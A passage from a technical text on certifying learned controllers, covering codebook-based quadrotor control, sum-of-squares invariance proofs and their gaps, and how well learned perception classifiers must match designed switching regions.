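An encoder maps the state $x$ to a point $z = Wx + b$ and finds the nearest of $M$ stored points $e_1, \ldots, e_M$, called codes. This step is known as vector quantization. A decoder then turns that code into a control signal. The encoder and the codes together form a state classifier $C_X$, which labels each state with the number of its nearest code.

A state belongs to region $i$ if no other code is closer to $z$ than $e_i$:

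$$\|Wx + b - e_i\|^2 \le \|Wx + b - e_j\|^2 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The term $\|Wx + b\|^2$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$2(e_j - e_i) \cdot (Wx + b) \le \|e_j\|^2 - \|e_i\|^2.$$

This is linear in $x$, so each bounded region is a convex polytope with at most $M - 1$ faces. Regions that extend to infinity matter only where they overlap $S$. A nonlinear encoder would give curved regions, which are much harder to verify. The matrix $W$ is invertible, so the encoder never maps two different states to the same point, and it maps some state exactly to each code.

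The canyon classifier with tilted surfaces fits this scheme. With $z = x = (\psi, d)$, put one code at the origin for "forward" and the other two at

$$\pm\frac{2c}{1+k^2}\,(1,\ k).$$

The borders between the regions are then the lines $\psi + kd = \pm c$. For $c = \pi/12$ and $k = 0.62$, the outer codes lie at about $\pm(0.38,\ 0.23)$. Training can adjust the partition by moving the codes, which shifts or tilts the borders.

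### What training minimizes

Choosing the nearest code interferes with gradient descent, because a small change in $z$ usually leaves the chosen code the same and otherwise makes it jump to another. The standard workaround is the straight-through estimator, which uses the code $e$ in the forward calculation but treats it as if it were $z$ when computing gradients. *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (Fifty, Junkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the gradient then bypasses the quantization step. Every state in a region therefore passes the same gradient from the decoder back to $z$. *DiVeQ* (Vali, Bäckström and Solin, 2026) instead models quantization as adding an error vector, which still selects a single code but lets gradients through.

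An ordinary vector-quantized autoencoder, which compresses data and then reconstructs it, has a loss with three terms:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}(z) - e\|^2 + \beta\,\|z - \mathrm{sg}(e)\|^2.$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second pulls the chosen code towards the encoder's output, and the third keeps the output close to the code.

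A control decoder produces a signal instead of a copy of the state, so the loss has to depend on the motion that the signal causes. A simple penalty, $\max\{0,\ V - \rho\}$ evaluated along a simulated trajectory, is zero as long as the state stays in $S$. Yuceel and colleagues run their training simulations on a polynomial approximation of the quadrotor's equations.

A penalty of this kind gives no information about states deep inside $S$, because the system cannot leave $S$ from them within 0.02 seconds, whatever the controller does. Sampling near the boundary concentrates the training on states where the choice of signal matters. In twelve dimensions, uniform sampling already places many samples near the boundary. If $V$ is quadratic, half the volume of $S$ lies where $V$ exceeds 89% of $\rho$.

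Yuceel and colleagues also add an entropy pressure, a term weighted by $\lambda_{\mathrm{pr}}$ that penalizes use of the codebook. This entropy is usually $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of states assigned to code $i$. It is low when a few codes handle most states, so raising the weight pushes the network to use fewer codes. Training starts with 8,192 codes. Afterwards, Yuceel and colleagues remove the rarely used ones and reassign their states to the nearest remaining code, which keeps the regions convex and leaves fewer to verify.

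### How many codes the quadrotor used

Yuceel and colleagues compared the trained controllers with three alternatives, running each from 100,000 starting states spread uniformly over $S$. A run counted as a failure if the quadrotor left $S$ within 10 seconds. Two of the alternatives use a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard feedback design based on a linear model.

| Regions | Source of the control signals | Number of regions | Failures in 100,000 runs |
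|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, rare codes removed | Learned with the regions | 26 | 21 |
| Learned, all used codes kept | Learned with the regions | 171 | 11 |
| Learned, all used codes kept | LQR response from each region's centre | 171 | 100,000 |
| Grid, two intervals per variable | Separately trained network | 4,096 | 25 |
| Grid, five intervals per variable | LQR feedback | 2.2 million | 23,130 |

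The third row keeps the learned regions but replaces each learned signal with the one an LQR controller would give at the region's centre. Every run failed, which shows how much the learned signals matter. Presumably the regions are so large that they contain states needing a quite different response from the one at the centre. Yuceel and colleagues attribute the fine grid's failures to variation within its cells, but the coarse grid has far larger cells and almost no failures.

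The difference between 21 and 25 failures is well within random variation, so the controller with 26 regions is about as reliable as the coarse grid, with 157 times fewer regions. This 157-fold reduction is for the controller with 26 regions, although the paper's conclusion reports it for one with 14 signals. For 14 signals, the ratio would be 293.

The ratio also depends heavily on the baseline, since each additional variable would double the number of cells in the coarse grid. Yuceel and colleagues removed rare codes from their own controller but did not report merging grid cells with similar signals. The saving is also smaller when measured in bits, since identifying one of 4,096 cells takes 12 bits per decision and identifying one of 26 takes 4.7.

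In a separate test, increasing the entropy pressure in steps reduced the number of signals from 36 to 14 while nearly all runs stayed in $S$. With fewer than 14 signals, less than 10% of runs stayed in $S$.

### The certification procedure

Yuceel and colleagues also try to prove that no trajectory leaves $S$. Their method, iterative forward certification, processes each region separately, one constant input at a time.

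**Enclosing the motion.** The algorithm first simulates the centre $c$ of the region under the input $u$, for the segment length $\tau = 0.01$ s. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the velocities, two trajectories under the same input separate by a factor of at most $e^{L\tau}$. The algorithm therefore enlarges the region $A$ by this factor and moves it along with the centre:

$$B = \bigcup_{0 \le t \le \tau} \big\{\phi_t^{\,u}(c) + e^{L\tau}(x - c) : x \in A\big\}.$$

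It then encloses $B$ in a polytope $\tilde{A}$. The constant $L$ must hold throughout $\tilde{A}$, but $\tilde{A}$ depends on $L$. The algorithm therefore guesses $L$, computes $\tilde{A}$ and checks whether the constant for $\tilde{A}$ is larger than the guess. If it is, it raises the guess and repeats.

Near hover thrust, tilting the quadrotor changes its sideways acceleration by about 9.8 m/s² per radian, so $L$ is at least 9.8 in units of metres, seconds and radians. Each segment then enlarges the region by at least 10% in every direction, which more than triples its twelve-dimensional volume.

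**Testing the level.** Next, the algorithm tries to prove that

$$\dot{V}(x) = \nabla V(x) \cdot \tilde{f}(x, u) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in \tilde{A} \cap S,$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the polynomial model. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative, and a computer can search for such sums by semidefinite programming, a well-understood kind of convex optimization. If $\tilde{A}$ consists of the states with $a_l \cdot x \le \beta_l$ for every $l$, it is enough to find sums of squares $\sigma_0$, $\sigma_1$ and $\tau_l$ such that

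$$-\dot{V} = \sigma_0 + \sigma_1\,(\rho - V) + \sum_l \tau_l\,(\beta_l - a_l \cdot x).$$

Every term on the right is non-negative in $\tilde{A} \cap S$, so $\dot{V}$ cannot be positive there. The sums of squares play the same role as the non-negative multipliers in the canyon proof, but they can vary with the state.

A system with one variable shows such a certificate in full. Let $\dot{x} = x/2 + u$, $V = x^2$ and $S = [-1, 1]$, with $u = -1$ for states in $[0, 1]$. Then $\dot{V} = x^2 - 2x$, and

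$$2x - x^2 = \big(1 + (1-x)^2\big)\,x + x^2\,(1 - x).$$

On $[0, 1]$ both $x$ and $1 - x$ are non-negative, and both multipliers are sums of squares, so $V$ cannot increase. The search is much larger for the quadrotor because, with twelve variables, testing whether even one degree-four polynomial is a sum of squares involves a 91-by-91 matrix.

If the test succeeds, the algorithm uses $\tilde{A} \cap S$ as the starting region for the next segment and repeats both steps with the next input. Once every segment for every region passes, every trajectory is back in $S$ at the next decision, and the same argument applies from there.

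The polytope $\tilde{A}$ may extend beyond $S$, where the test proves nothing. To handle this, Yuceel and colleagues consider the time $t_e$ when a trajectory that starts strictly inside $S$ would first leave it. Until then the trajectory is in $\tilde{A} \cap S$, where $V$ cannot increase, so $V$ is no larger at $t_e$ than at the start. This is a contradiction, because $V$ must rise to $\rho$ for the trajectory to leave $S$.

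As with the canyon enclosure, a failed test does not show that a controller is unsafe. Controllers with the most codes tended to pass, some with intermediate numbers failed, and none passed at or beyond the point where invariance collapsed.

### Problems with the proof

The checks that follow are original analysis, not published findings.

The most serious problem occurs at hover. In the one-variable example, the state 0 moves to about −0.01 in 0.01 seconds, so the enclosure of $[0, 1]$ must include negative states. At $x = -0.01$, $\dot{V}$ is about 0.02, so the test fails. The failure isn't dangerous, because the state is still close to the middle of $S$. But no constant input would help. Even with $u = 0$, $\dot{V} = x^2$, which is positive on both sides of zero.

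The same happens to the quadrotor for any quadratic $V$ with its minimum at hover. If the constant input is not exactly the hover input, the quadrotor accelerates away from hover, and $V$ rises for nearby states already displaced in that direction. If it is exactly the hover input, a level quadrotor slightly to one side of its target and drifting slowly outward keeps drifting. Along one horizontal axis, with position $p$ and velocity $v$,

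$$V = a p^2 + 2b\,pv + c v^2, \qquad \dot{V} = 2v\,(ap + bv).$$

Since $a$ is positive, $\dot{V}$ is positive whenever $p$ and $v$ have the same sign and $v$ is small enough compared with $p$. Such states exist arbitrarily close to hover. Putting hover on the border between regions doesn't avoid them, because the enlargement makes every $\tilde{A}$ extend past the border. The condition in the proof therefore cannot hold for the region that contains hover. A program that reports success must either treat this region differently or accept some positive values of $\dot{V}$ as numerical error.

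A test restricted to the boundary would avoid this. Suppose $\dot{V} < 0$ at every state in $\tilde{A}$ where $V = \rho$. Then a trajectory that reaches $V = \rho$ immediately moves back inside, whatever $V$ did earlier. In the one-variable example, the only such state is $x = 1$, where $\dot{V} = -1$. The strict inequality also covers trajectories that start on the boundary. The published argument does not, because $V$ could equal $\rho$ both at the start and at $t_e$ without contradiction. If the region around hover were small enough that $\tilde{A}$ did not touch the boundary, no states in $\tilde{A}$ would need checking.

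The enclosure $B$ can also miss states that the system reaches, because it keeps the shape of the region, while the Lipschitz bound limits how far apart two trajectories get but not in which direction. For example, a drifting vehicle with $\dot{p} = v$ and $\dot{v} = 0$ has $L = 1$, so the algorithm enlarges a region with $p$ within 1 millimetre of zero and $v$ within 1 m/s by 1%. But a vehicle that starts at 1 millimetre and moves at 1 m/s reaches 11 millimetres after 0.01 seconds, far outside $B$. The formula is correct if the norm matches the shape of the region, or if a ball around the moving centre replaces the enlarged region. A ball would be safe but larger, which makes the test harder to pass. The error is less likely for regions of similar width in all directions than for thin ones.

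The search for $L$ could go on forever. Yuceel and colleagues argue that it must end because the velocities are globally Lipschitz, but a polynomial with quadratic terms is not. Any value the search does find is still valid.

### Certified controllers that left the safe set

Up to 0.01% of simulated runs with certified controllers left $S$. Yuceel and colleagues attribute this to integration error that accumulates over the run. The simulations used the same polynomial model as the certificate, so a difference between models cannot be the cause.

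Accumulated error is not a convincing explanation either. It can move the simulated quadrotor to a different state in $S$, but the certificate covers every state in $S$. Any exit from $S$ has to happen within a single 0.02-second period, so only the integration error from that period matters. Yuceel and colleagues used RK4, a fourth-order method that should be very accurate over such a short time.

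They report that fewer than 0.000036% of single signals took the quadrotor out of $S$. A 10-second run contains 500 decisions, so at that maximum rate about 0.018% of runs would leave $S$, enough to account for the observed exits without any accumulation. The flaws in the proof and the tolerances of the numerical solver are therefore at least as plausible as accumulation as causes of the exits. Recording the state at the last decision before each exit and re-simulating that period with a much smaller step would show whether integration error caused it.

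### The polynomial model

The real quadrotor equations contain sines and cosines, which a sum-of-squares test cannot handle directly. To justify the polynomial model, Yuceel and colleagues simulated both models for 0.02 seconds from 10 million sampled states and compared the values of $V$. The largest difference was 0.007, or 0.14% of $\rho$, and 99% of the differences were at most 0.0003, an error they call negligible.

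The 0.007 difference is small, but the certificate leaves no margin for it. The test allows $V$ to stay at exactly 5, so a quadrotor that follows the real equations could end the period at 5.007, outside $S$. If $V$ is quadratic, nearly 1% of $S$ lies within 0.007 of the boundary level. A stronger test could require the polynomial model to end each period with $V$ at most 4.993. If 0.007 were a true upper bound on the difference, the real quadrotor would then be in $S$ at every decision. But 0.007 is only the largest difference found in 10 million samples, which in twelve dimensions correspond to a grid with fewer than four points per variable, so the true maximum may be larger.

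Describing orientation with a unit quaternion instead of three angles removes most of the approximation, because the sines and cosines become exact polynomials in the quaternion's four components. This adds one state variable and the constraint that the quaternion has length 1. *Approximate Optimal Controller Synthesis for Cart-Poles and Quadrotors via Sums-of-Squares* (2023) applies sum-of-squares conditions to a 13-state quadrotor model in this form. Its controller varies its output continuously with the state instead of choosing from a short list of signals, but the result shows that sum-of-squares methods can handle a model of this size.

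### Whether 14 signals are a minimum

Yuceel and colleagues suggest that their quadrotor needs at least about 14 signals, though a different architecture might need fewer. Invariance entropy, the growth rate that gives a lower bound on the number of signals, does not support this figure. For a linear system, *Invariance Pressure for Control Systems* (2017) expresses the version of entropy that allows arbitrarily small departures from the set as a sum over the system's eigenvalues. Only eigenvalues with positive real parts contribute, because only they make deviations grow exponentially.

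Near hover, a quadrotor has no exponentially growing modes. Torque changes its rotation rate, the rate changes its tilt, the tilt changes its velocity, and the velocity changes its position. The eigenvalues of this chain are all zero, so deviations grow only as powers of time. The linear model therefore has zero entropy, and the bound requires only one signal. Exact invariance can require more information, but Yao's example depends on a very thin set, and the quadrotor's safe set is not thin.

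A geometric argument gives a somewhat better bound, at least for the linear model and a quadratic $V$ that both split into independent parts for thrust, roll, pitch and yaw. Each input is measured as its difference from the hover input. For every direction in the four-dimensional input space, some state on the boundary needs an input with a component against that direction to keep $V$ from rising. Any four inputs leave at least one direction unopposed, so the quadrotor needs at least five.

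The collapse below 14 codes may instead come from the shape of the regions. In twelve dimensions, a bounded polytope has at least 13 faces, and each face of a nearest-code region borders the region of a different code, so a bounded region needs at least 14 codes. With 13 or fewer, every region extends to the boundary of $S$, including the one that contains hover, and the same constant input has to work both near hover and for states about to leave $S$. The match with the observed number may be a coincidence, since invariance does not always require a bounded region. In the one-variable example, two signals are enough although neither region is bounded. Repeating the experiment with a curved encoder or a system of another dimension would test the explanation.

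### Feedback laws in place of fixed signals

The trouble at hover arises because each signal is constant while the state varies. An action can also be a feedback law, whose input shrinks as the quadrotor approaches its target. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, build a library of such laws. Law $i$ gives the tracking error $z$ the dynamics $\dot{z} = A_i z$, plus a term from the changing reference path. A single pair of positive definite matrices $P$ and $Q$ must satisfy

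$$A_i^{\mathsf T}P + PA_i \preceq -Q \quad \text{for every } i,$$

which means that without the reference term, $V = z^{\mathsf T}Pz$ falls under every law in every state except $z = 0$. With the reference term, $V$ can rise near the centre, but the proof only needs it not to rise on the boundary.

Every law in the library is therefore allowed in every state of the certified set, and a network can switch among them in any order without affecting invariance. In the canyon's notation, every $S_b$ equals $S$, so a wrong label can worsen performance but not safety. By contrast, a signal from Yuceel and colleagues that suits one region can take a quadrotor in another region out of $S$.

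However, each law needs continuous, accurate values for 14 quantities, including acceleration and its rate of change, whereas the codebook controller only has to identify the right region every 0.02 seconds. Tsai and colleagues' proof also assumes an exact model and motors that never reach their limits. They examine sensor noise and delay only in simulation.

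## From regions of states to sensor readings

The canyon vehicle cannot use its state classifier $C_X$, because $C_X$ needs the heading and offset and the vehicle receives only 200 range readings. A second classifier, $C_Y$, has to reproduce the labels of $C_X$ from those readings. The invariance proof applies to the vehicle only if the two classifiers agree closely enough, and that agreement is hard to establish from a finite number of scans.

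### Labelling the scans

The engineer first records measurements at known states, which gives pairs $(x_k, y_k)$. A simulator supplies the states for free, while a real vehicle needs a second, more accurate positioning system during this phase. The state classifier then turns each pair into a training example:

$$(x_k,\ y_k) \;\longrightarrow\; \big(y_k,\ C_X(x_k)\big).$$

For example, the classifier with tilt $k = 0.62$ turns right when $\psi + 0.62d$ exceeds $c = \pi/12 \approx 0.262$. At $\psi = 0.2$ and $d = 0.3$, this sum is 0.386, so the scan from that state gets the label "turn right". With the same heading but $d = -0.3$, the sum is 0.014, so the label is "forward". The engineer then discards the states and trains a classifier on the labelled scans.

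Any sufficiently flexible classifier will work. Poonawala and colleagues used support vector machines for the laser scans and suggest convolutional neural networks for camera images. Their 2019 method required an explicit approximation of the sensor map $H$, but this method uses the recorded pairs instead.

People have to label very little. In the canyon, they labelled three states, and $C_X$ labelled all the other scans. But the labels are only as accurate as the recorded states. If the recorded heading is off by 0.1 radians, a scan taken well outside the margin band can get the wrong label.

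### The mismatch set

In state space, the trained classifier acts as $C_Y(H(x))$. Its switching surfaces will not coincide exactly with the designed ones, and they may be curved. The **mismatch set** contains the states where the two classifiers disagree:

$$E = \{x \in S : C_Y(H(x)) \ne C_X(x)\}.$$

The margin band allows for some disagreement. With $s = \psi + kd$, the canyon proof permits the following labels.

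| Value of $s$ | Permitted labels $B_\Delta(x)$ |
|---|---|
| $s > c + \Delta$ | Turn right |
| $c - \Delta \le s \le c + \Delta$ | Turn right, forward |
| $-c + \Delta < s < c - \Delta$ | Forward |
| $-c - \Delta \le s \le -c + \Delta$ | Forward, turn left |
| $s < -c - \Delta$ | Turn left |

The proof carries over from $C_X$ to $C_Y$ only if

$$C_Y(H(x)) \in B_\Delta(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

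Every mismatch must therefore lie inside a margin band, and the wrong label must be the one from the other side of that band. For example, choosing "turn left" in the band between "forward" and "turn right" would violate the condition. If the controller can switch at any moment, the condition must also hold in a thin layer just outside $S$, because a forbidden action there could carry the vehicle outward from the boundary.

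A classifier that violates this condition may still be safe. With $\Delta = 0.05$ radians of heading, the bands allow more than one label in only about 6% of $S$. But with one decision every 0.1 seconds in a straight canyon, all three actions are allowed in about 96% of $S$, so most mismatches would be harmless. An engineer with an accurate model can test $C_Y$ against the allowed actions instead. The band condition is stricter, but it also keeps the vehicle's behaviour, including its progress along the canyon, close to the design.

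Poonawala and colleagues choose $\Delta$ before training $C_Y$ and give no method for checking afterwards that the mismatches fit inside the band. In their conclusion, they write only that $C_Y$ "approximately" creates the designed boundaries.

### How dense the scans must be

The sample counts and gap sizes below are original calculations, not published results. They treat metres and radians alike and assume the band has a half-width of 0.05.

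The 2021 experiment used 180 scans from a unit square of states, but $S$ measures $\pi$ by 1. If the square was centred on the origin, it contained no heading beyond 0.5 radians. Part of the switching surface would then lie outside the square, since at $d = -0.5$ a classifier with tilt 0.62 switches to "turn right" at 0.57 radians. The labels in the rest of $S$ depend on how the support vector machines extrapolate to unfamiliar scans.

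There are gaps between scans even inside the square. On a regular grid of 12 by 15 points, a state can be up to about 0.05 from the nearest scan. With 180 random points, that distance can reach about 0.1, and about a quarter of the square is more than 0.05 from any scan. The published description, "uniformly sampled", fits either arrangement.

Correct labels at the samples prove nothing about the states between them unless something limits how quickly the classifier's output can change. Suppose $C_Y$ computes a score $q(y)$ and turns right when the score is positive. As a function of the state, the score is $\varphi(x) = q(H(x))$. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant for $\varphi$, and suppose that every state outside the band is within a distance $r \le \Delta$ of a sample $x_k$ that $C_Y$ labels correctly with

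$$|\varphi(x_k)| > L\,r.$$

Then $C_Y$ also labels every state $x$ outside the band correctly. The score can change by at most

$$|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x_k)| \le L\,|x - x_k| \le L\,r < |\varphi(x_k)|$$

between the two states, so it has the same sign at both. Because $x$ is more than $\Delta$ from the designed surface and $x_k$ is at most $\Delta$ from $x$, both states are also on the same side of that surface and have the same correct label. This is a covering argument, because it covers $S$ with discs around the samples and proves the label throughout each disc.

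The requirement on the score makes the necessary spacing smaller than $\Delta$. Consider a state just outside the band whose nearest sample is closer to the surface by $r$. Even if the score is zero on the designed surface and rises at the maximum rate $L$, the sample's score is only $L(\Delta - r)$. This exceeds $Lr$ only if

$$r < \Delta/2.$$

A regular grid over all of $S$ then needs about 2,500 scans, or about 37,000 if the band's half-width is only 0.013, as the scaling in the published training problem implies.

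The number of scans falls sharply if their spacing grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest switching surface. Far from the surface the score can be large, so one scan can cover a large disc. A few hundred scans are then enough for a band of half-width 0.05. This count is the best case, because it assumes that the score rises everywhere as steeply as $L$ permits.

The weak point is $L$. An engineer can bound how quickly a given neural network's score changes with the scan, but how quickly the scan changes with the state depends on the unknown map $H$, which may not even have a Lipschitz constant. For example, when a laser beam slides off the edge of a boulder, its reading jumps to the distance of the wall behind it.

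### Earlier bounds on perception error

Researchers first developed arguments of this kind for controllers that estimate part of the state. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, consider a known linear system and a learned perception map $p$ that predicts some linear function $Cx$ of the state, such as a car's position, from an image. If the error $e(x) = p(H(x)) - Cx$ changes at a rate of at most $\sigma$ near a training state $x_k$, then

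$$|e(x)| \le |e(x_k)| + \sigma\,|x - x_k|.$$

This bound can also help justify a margin band. Suppose the canyon vehicle learns to estimate $s = \psi + kd$ from a scan and turns right when the estimate exceeds $c$. If the estimate is always within $\gamma$ of the true value, the vehicle can turn the wrong way only where $s$ is within $\gamma$ of $c$. Every mismatch then lies inside a band with $\Delta = \gamma$.

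To estimate $\sigma$, Dean and colleagues collect many more samples around each training state and use the steepest change they observe. They prove that adding a correction to this value gives a true upper bound. The correction shrinks as the samples become denser, but it contains a Lipschitz constant of the error, which is also unknown. More data therefore makes the result less sensitive to the smoothness assumption without removing it.

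Their main theorem addresses the feedback problem. A perception error moves the system away from the training data, where the perception error grows. Let $D$ be the system's distance from the data without perception errors, $R_0$ the largest error on the training data, and $G$ the factor by which the controller can turn perception errors into deviations. The actual distance $\delta$ satisfies

$$\delta \le D + G\,(R_0 + \sigma\delta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \le \frac{D + G R_0}{1 - \sigma G} \quad \text{if } \sigma G < 1.$$

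For example, with $D = 0.1$ m, $R_0 = 0.02$ m, $G = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the system stays within 0.24 m of its training data. The bound grows to 1.2 m at $\sigma = 0.9$, and there is no bound at $\sigma = 1$. The bound must also be smaller than the radius within which $\sigma$ is valid. The perception error is at most $(\sigma D + R_0)/(1 - \sigma G)$. The preprint omits the $\sigma$ in the numerator, and its formula is reliable only when $\sigma$ is at most 1.

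The tests used synthetic images of a moving circle and the driving simulator CARLA, with 200 runs for each controller. Controllers designed with the robustness condition stayed near the training data, but standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed. The CARLA network needed about 30,000 training images for a single reference route. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of that route, whereas keeping the canyon's safe set invariant requires reliable labels everywhere in $S$.

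In 2020, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended the approach to nonlinear systems. They describe the safe set by $h(x) \ge 0$ and strengthen the usual limit on how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot{h}(\hat{x}, u) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat{x})) + \epsilon\,(a + b\,\|u\|).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state, $\epsilon$ bounds its error, and the constants $a$ and $b$ come from Lipschitz bounds on the terms of the inequality. A controller that satisfies the inequality at the estimate also satisfies the ordinary condition at every state within $\epsilon$ of the estimate, including the true state.

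Solving for $\epsilon$ gives the largest tolerable error at each state. This tolerance is large where the inputs strongly affect $h$, or where the system would stay safe without input. Using a simple model of how errors shrink with more data, Dean and colleagues convert the tolerance into a minimum number of training samples near each state. Like the canyon calculation, their result supports uneven sampling. However, their controller chooses from a continuous range of inputs and must vary smoothly, so the theorem does not cover a classifier that switches among three actions.

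A test of the method used a simulated Segway and 800 labelled camera images from a grid of positions and pitch angles. In the plotted runs, the robust controller kept the Segway in its safe set and the standard one did not. The largest error in the robust controller's run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 it allowed for, so its assumption failed even though the run was safe.

In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) replace the fixed error bound with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a probability distribution for each prediction. For each perceived state, the model computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability. They train a controller and a barrier function together so that the safety condition holds throughout each ellipsoid. Where training fails, the algorithm collects more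 samples and tries again, so the samples concentrate where an inaccurate estimate would prevent safe control.

In three simulated systems, between 58% and 85% of test runs left the safe set when the controller treated the perceived state as the true state. The test runs started from states from which the system would leave the safe set within a second without control. With the new method, fewer runs left the safe set, and adaptive sampling did better than uniform sampling with the same number of samples.

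The invariance theorem assumes that the ellipsoid always contains the true state, but a 95% ellipsoid does not guarantee this. Sun and colleagues warn that the confidence level applies to each state separately, not to a whole trajectory. If each ellipsoid independently had a 5% chance of missing the true state, a run with 20 estimates would have a 64% chance of at least one miss.

### What random tests can establish

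Random testing needs no assumption about smoothness. Suppose an engineer draws 180 fresh test states at random from $S$, and $C_Y$ gives a permitted label at every one. If $C_Y$ gave a forbidden label in a fraction $p$ of $S$, it would pass all 180 tests with probability $(1-p)^{180}$. This probability is below 5% when $p$ exceeds about 1.7%, so the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1.7%. The 180 training scans cannot serve as these tests because training fitted $C_Y$ to their labels.

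The result does not show where the remaining errors are. Errors covering 1.7% of $S$ could form a single disc with a radius of 0.13, which would not fit inside the margin band. The dangerous patch described earlier, near the edge, covers only 0.5% of $S$, so there is about a 42% chance that all 180 random tests would miss it.

More tests lower the bound on the error rate but cannot rule out every error. With 3,000 error-free tests, the error rate is at most 0.1%, which still permits a patch of forbidden errors about 0.06 wide on each side. An invariance proof must exclude such errors. A covering argument excludes them at every state outside the band, but it depends on a constant that nobody has measured, whereas the statistical bound depends only on fair sampling.

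### Perception contracts

The condition on mismatches is an instance of a more general idea. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a **perception contract** for a perception module $h$, which maps the state $x$ and the surroundings $e$ to an output $z$. The contract $M$ assigns to each state a set of possible outputs, and it must satisfy two conditions. With $g$ for the controller and $f$ for the motion over one time step, they are:

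$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Conformance:}\quad & h(x, e) \in M(x) && \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and every } e \text{ considered}, \\
\text{Correctness:}\quad & f(x, g(z)) \in S && \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and } z \in M(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

If both conditions hold, $S$ is invariant, because from any state in $S$ the real output leads to a next state in $S$. A larger $M(x)$ makes conformance easier to satisfy and correctness harder.

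The margin band is a contract whose outputs are labels. If $h$ is $C_Y(H(x))$ and $M(x) = B_\Delta(x)$, conformance means that every mismatch lies inside a band and takes the neighbouring label. The multipliers prove correctness for the modelled vehicle, but in continuous time. For a controller that decides at intervals, a contract on labels is correct exactly when $M(x)$ contains only allowed actions. The full set of allowed actions $A(x)$ is therefore the largest correct contract, and any perception module that violates it fails to keep the system in $S$ from at least one starting state.

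A contract can permit different errors in different states. In the earlier scalar example, with $a = 1.5$ and pushes of $\pm 0.5$, the controller uses only the sign of the reading. Both pushes are allowed when $|x| \le 1/3$, so the contract can accept any reading there. For $x > 1/3$ it can accept any nonnegative reading. At $x = 0.8$ it can therefore tolerate an error of 0.8, well above the uniform limit of 1/3.

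One of two ways to construct a contract is to start from safety, as Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) do in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. For a car that keeps its lane and a robot that drives between rows of corn, they fit a piecewise affine function to the perception module's outputs and use it as the centre of $M(x)$. They then make each set as large as safety permits and check the result with program analysis. Their model is correct by construction, but the real perception module may not conform to it. In some conditions over 90% of the real outputs fell inside the sets, but the match was poor in parts of the state space.

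Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, first use regression on sampled data to fit the centre of $M(x)$, and choose the radius so that $M(x)$ contains a desired share of the sampled outputs. They then test whether the contract is correct. If it is not, they narrow the range of states and surroundings and try again, until they find a correct contract or a counterexample. They applied the method to an aircraft landing by camera from 2,300 metres away and to a drone flying through a series of gates. They also prove that conformance has to hold only on a set that contains every state the system reaches, and a crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough.

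To measure conformance, Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ random samples satisfies the contract, the true share $p$ satisfies

$$p \ge \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. To bring the gap down to one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 samples. For 180 error-free tests, the formula gives an error rate of up to 9.1%, a much weaker bound than the 1.7% from the exact calculation.

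The inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling, but their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it counts. The measured share can therefore be too high, and using separate test samples would fix this. Even then, 99% conformance doesn't satisfy the definition, which requires every output to lie in its set. Miao and colleagues likewise write that earlier work validated conformance only empirically, because real perception systems depend on their surroundings in complex ways.

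### How coarse a camera can be

Yuceel and colleagues tested how much image detail their learned quadrotor controller needs. In the simulation, the quadrotor's camera views an ArUco marker, a square black-and-white pattern used as a visual reference. A neural network called the observer estimates all twelve state variables from the current image and the previous four. The controller, which they did not retrain, then looks up the region containing the estimated state.

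They trained the observer with two penalties, one for errors in the estimated state and one for choosing the wrong region. For each image resolution, they trained a new observer and ran the quadrotor for 10 seconds from each of 1,000 random starting states in $S$.

| Image size | Runs that never left $S$ |
|---|---|
| Down to about 65 × 65 pixels | About 99% |
| 40 × 40 pixels | About 58% |
| Below 30 × 30 pixels | Almost none |

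Even the good result is much worse than control with exact states, where at most about one run in 5,000 left $S$. The controller's certificate covers only exact states, so it implies nothing about how many runs should succeed with a camera.

Yuceel and colleagues also report that the quadrotor was in $S$ at the end of its control signals more than 99% of the time, down to about 30 pixels. They interpret this to mean that the quadrotor left $S$ briefly and then returned. It is unclear whether this is a percentage of runs or of individual signals. A 10-second run contains 500 signals, so if it is a percentage of signals, an average of almost five per run could still end with the quadrotor outside $S$.

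The experiment does not show that fewer regions make sensing easier. It used one fixed controller, without comparing it to one with more regions, and the observer estimated the full state at every resolution. A test of the claim would vary the number of regions while keeping the camera and the observer's design the same.

The two penalties in the observer's training are relevant to the canyon method, which trains $C_Y$ on labels alone. Yuceel and colleagues found training on region labels alone fragile, because every wrong region received the same penalty, whether it was next to the right one or far away. The observer therefore did not learn how the regions are arranged. The distance between the wrong region and the right one matters for safety because, near a border, the neighbouring region's signal often works too, while a distant region's signal may push the quadrotor out of $S$.

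In the canyon, the same kind of training penalizes "turn left" and "forward" equally when the correct action is "turn right". It also gives the same label to scans taken just beyond the switching surface and far beyond it. The recorded states contain the information needed to make these distinctions. Instead of discarding them, the engineer could train a network to predict $\psi + kd$ from the scan and then compare the prediction with $\pm c$. The vehicle would estimate only one number and still choose among three fixed actions. The prediction error would directly measure how wide the margin band has to be.

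## Checking a finished controller against a model of its sensor

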